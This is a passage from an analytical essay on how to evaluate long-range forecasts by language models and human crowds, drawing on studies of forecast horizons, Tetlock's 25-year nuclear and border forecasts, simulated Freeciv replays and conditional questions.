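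Researchers could look for such a switch among questions that have resolved. They would hide the outcomes of questions lasting more than 90 days, train the student on crowd forecasts for those questions and on outcomes for the rest, then score it on the hidden outcomes. Repeating this with limits of 30 and 365 days would show whether copying increases with the time span. Extending the trend to 25 years would still be a guess.

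Even without crowd labels, model rankings can change with how far ahead the models forecast. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for ranges of future quantities in the strategy game Freeciv. More capable models forecast better at 30 turns ahead (a correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but worse at 210 turns (−0.42, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02). The correlation also reversed for forecasts of US measles cases from the period before the vaccine, going from 0.64 at two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks.

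Capable models seem to lose their advantage because they extend rapid growth too far. They kept it when growth was steady instead of accelerating, even if a crash followed. In one extreme case, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that Brazil's hyperinflation might stabilize but still extended the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

The reversal didn't appear in yes-or-no forecasts about the game, where more capable models still did better at long range, so it is less of a worry for the probabilities that crowds usually supply. But a trainer who uses short-range scores to choose a student model for long-range forecasts of AI progress or epidemics could choose the wrong one.

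### People's forecasts after 25 years

The best evidence on forecasts over decades comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. The table gives Brier scores. The base rate is how often changes happened, which nobody could have known when the forecasts were made.

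| Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, but even the 25-year forecasts beat the base rate. On nuclear weapons, the group that did better at five years also did better at 25. This somewhat supports judging long-range forecasters by their shorter-range records, at least within one subject.

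The support is limited, though. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid. The 25-year nuclear result depends on India, Pakistan and North Korea. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to round to the nearest 10%, so 65% of their forecasts were zero.

The crowd's bias also varied with the time span. On nuclear weapons, the average forecast was 2 points too high at five years, about right at ten and 6 points too high at 25. A correction fitted to the ten-year outcomes would have missed the error at 25 years. But one more country acquiring nuclear weapons would have moved the 25-year base rate by more than 2 points, so the pattern may be due to chance.

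The evidence also suggests that people pay too little attention to deadlines. Most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening within five years gave it a lower chance over longer periods than a constant risk would imply. Questions that resolve soon would reveal little of this error, because it grows as the deadline moves further away.

For nuclear war, short-range accuracy didn't help in choosing between the two groups' long-range forecasts, because those were nearly the same. Proliferation specialists put the chance of war within ten years at 5% and the others put it at 13%, so the specialists scored better when no war came. But the specialists put the chance at 29% within 50 years and 40% within 100, while the others put it at 30% and 42%.

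Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a proper test of new long-range forecasts takes at least ten years. Old forecasts are a poor substitute because many are too vague to score or depend on data that nobody kept.

### Models that know only old text

Researchers could run such a test without waiting if the model knew nothing about recent decades. Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment as removing all modern knowledge from an AI and then asking it to forecast what came next. For example, researchers could train a model only on text from before 1997, fine-tune one copy on human forecasts made in 1997, and score it on what had happened by 2022.

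Nobody appears to have done this with crowd labels. Tetlock and colleagues' 1997 questions covered only 21 possible nuclear powers and 40 borders, far too few to train and test a student. Old documents can also contain later additions, such as a new preface or a corrected figure. Researchers who write more questions now will tend to ask about things that turned out to matter. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that questions written from news reports after the event contained so many clues to their answers that weak classifiers answered more than 80% of one set correctly.

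Merrill and colleagues took a simpler approach and removed the labels from historical data, so models saw only a series of numbers. This hides what the numbers measure, but it also removes most of the information a crowd would base its opinion on, so the approach can't test whether a student copies that opinion.

### Milestones on the way to a distant event

A trainer can also score forecasts of earlier events that affect the distant one. For a world war before 2050, a milestone might be a direct clash between two nuclear powers before 2030. The forecasts combine as follows:

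P(war) = P(clash) × P(war if clash) + P(no clash) × P(war if no clash)

Suppose the crowd and the best attainable forecast both give the clash a 20% chance, and both give war a 5% chance without one. If the crowd thinks a clash would lead to war 90% of the time and the right figure is 40%, the crowd's overall chance of war is 22% and the best forecast's is 12%. The milestone can't distinguish them, because the crowd is wrong only about how likely a clash is to lead to war. Milestones are more useful where the crowd's error concerns the near future, such as how fast military spending will rise.

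One could also score the distant event year by year. If the risk is constant, a 22% chance before 2050 means about 1.1% a year, and a 12% chance means about 0.5%. Distinguishing these annual rates using one year of outcomes, with the same power as before, would take about 6,500 independent questions of this kind.

### Games with many futures

Simulated worlds avoid the wait for questions to resolve, and they can be run again. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), Lee, Merrill and Karger have forecasters read a report on a Freeciv game at turn 60 and answer questions about the game up to 210 turns later. They suggest replaying the game from the same point many times with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event happens is then close to the best probability anyone could give it from the full state of the game.

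This would make copying much easier to detect. With 100 replays per question, the random part of each score difference would shrink to a tenth of its size. The earlier test of a 10-point error would take about 8 questions instead of 784, if the error were the same on each question. Researchers could add a known error to the labels for distant turns, train on outcomes for near ones, and measure how much of the error the student repeats.

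Existing results suggest caution about using these games as they are. The average Brier score of nine models rose from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.264 at 210, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The 4,655 yes-or-no questions also come from only 11 games. If score differences on questions from the same game had a correlation of 0.1, the full set would provide about as much information as 108 independent questions.

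*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 475 games and recorded hidden facts, such as how aggressive each civilization was. The researchers could therefore check intermediate predictions as well as final answers, and they found errors that checking only the final answers would have missed. Models with higher overall scores also tended to rank higher on real-world forecasting leaderboards, so the games measure something relevant to real-world forecasting.

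But a game can't reproduce the main reason to expect a student to copy a crowd's errors, which is that a language model has read a great deal about what people think of war and elections. It has read nothing about what people expect of a newly generated Freeciv world, so a student that ignored an artificial crowd error in the game might still copy a real crowd's error about war. Human forecasts of the games would help, but Lee, Merrill and Karger have only a pilot with ten people, whose pooled answers did about as well as spreading the probability evenly.

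### Questions that never resolve

Researchers can score conditional questions only when the conditions come true, and those conditions may be the ones people understood best. Replaying saved games with one change lets researchers score some of the questions they otherwise couldn't. When Li and colleagues did this, nine of eleven models predicted the size of the effects considerably worse than a constant forecast of no effect. Models that forecast unchanged games well weren't consistently good at predicting the effects of a change, so success on ordinary questions is weak evidence of success on conditional ones.

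Whether ChatGPT had a positive impact on English education is such a loose question that, even in a simulation, someone would have to define "positive". A researcher could substitute test scores or a survey of teachers and train the student on those outcomes. The student would then have a track record of predicting test scores or teachers' views, but it could still answer the original question by repeating what most people think.
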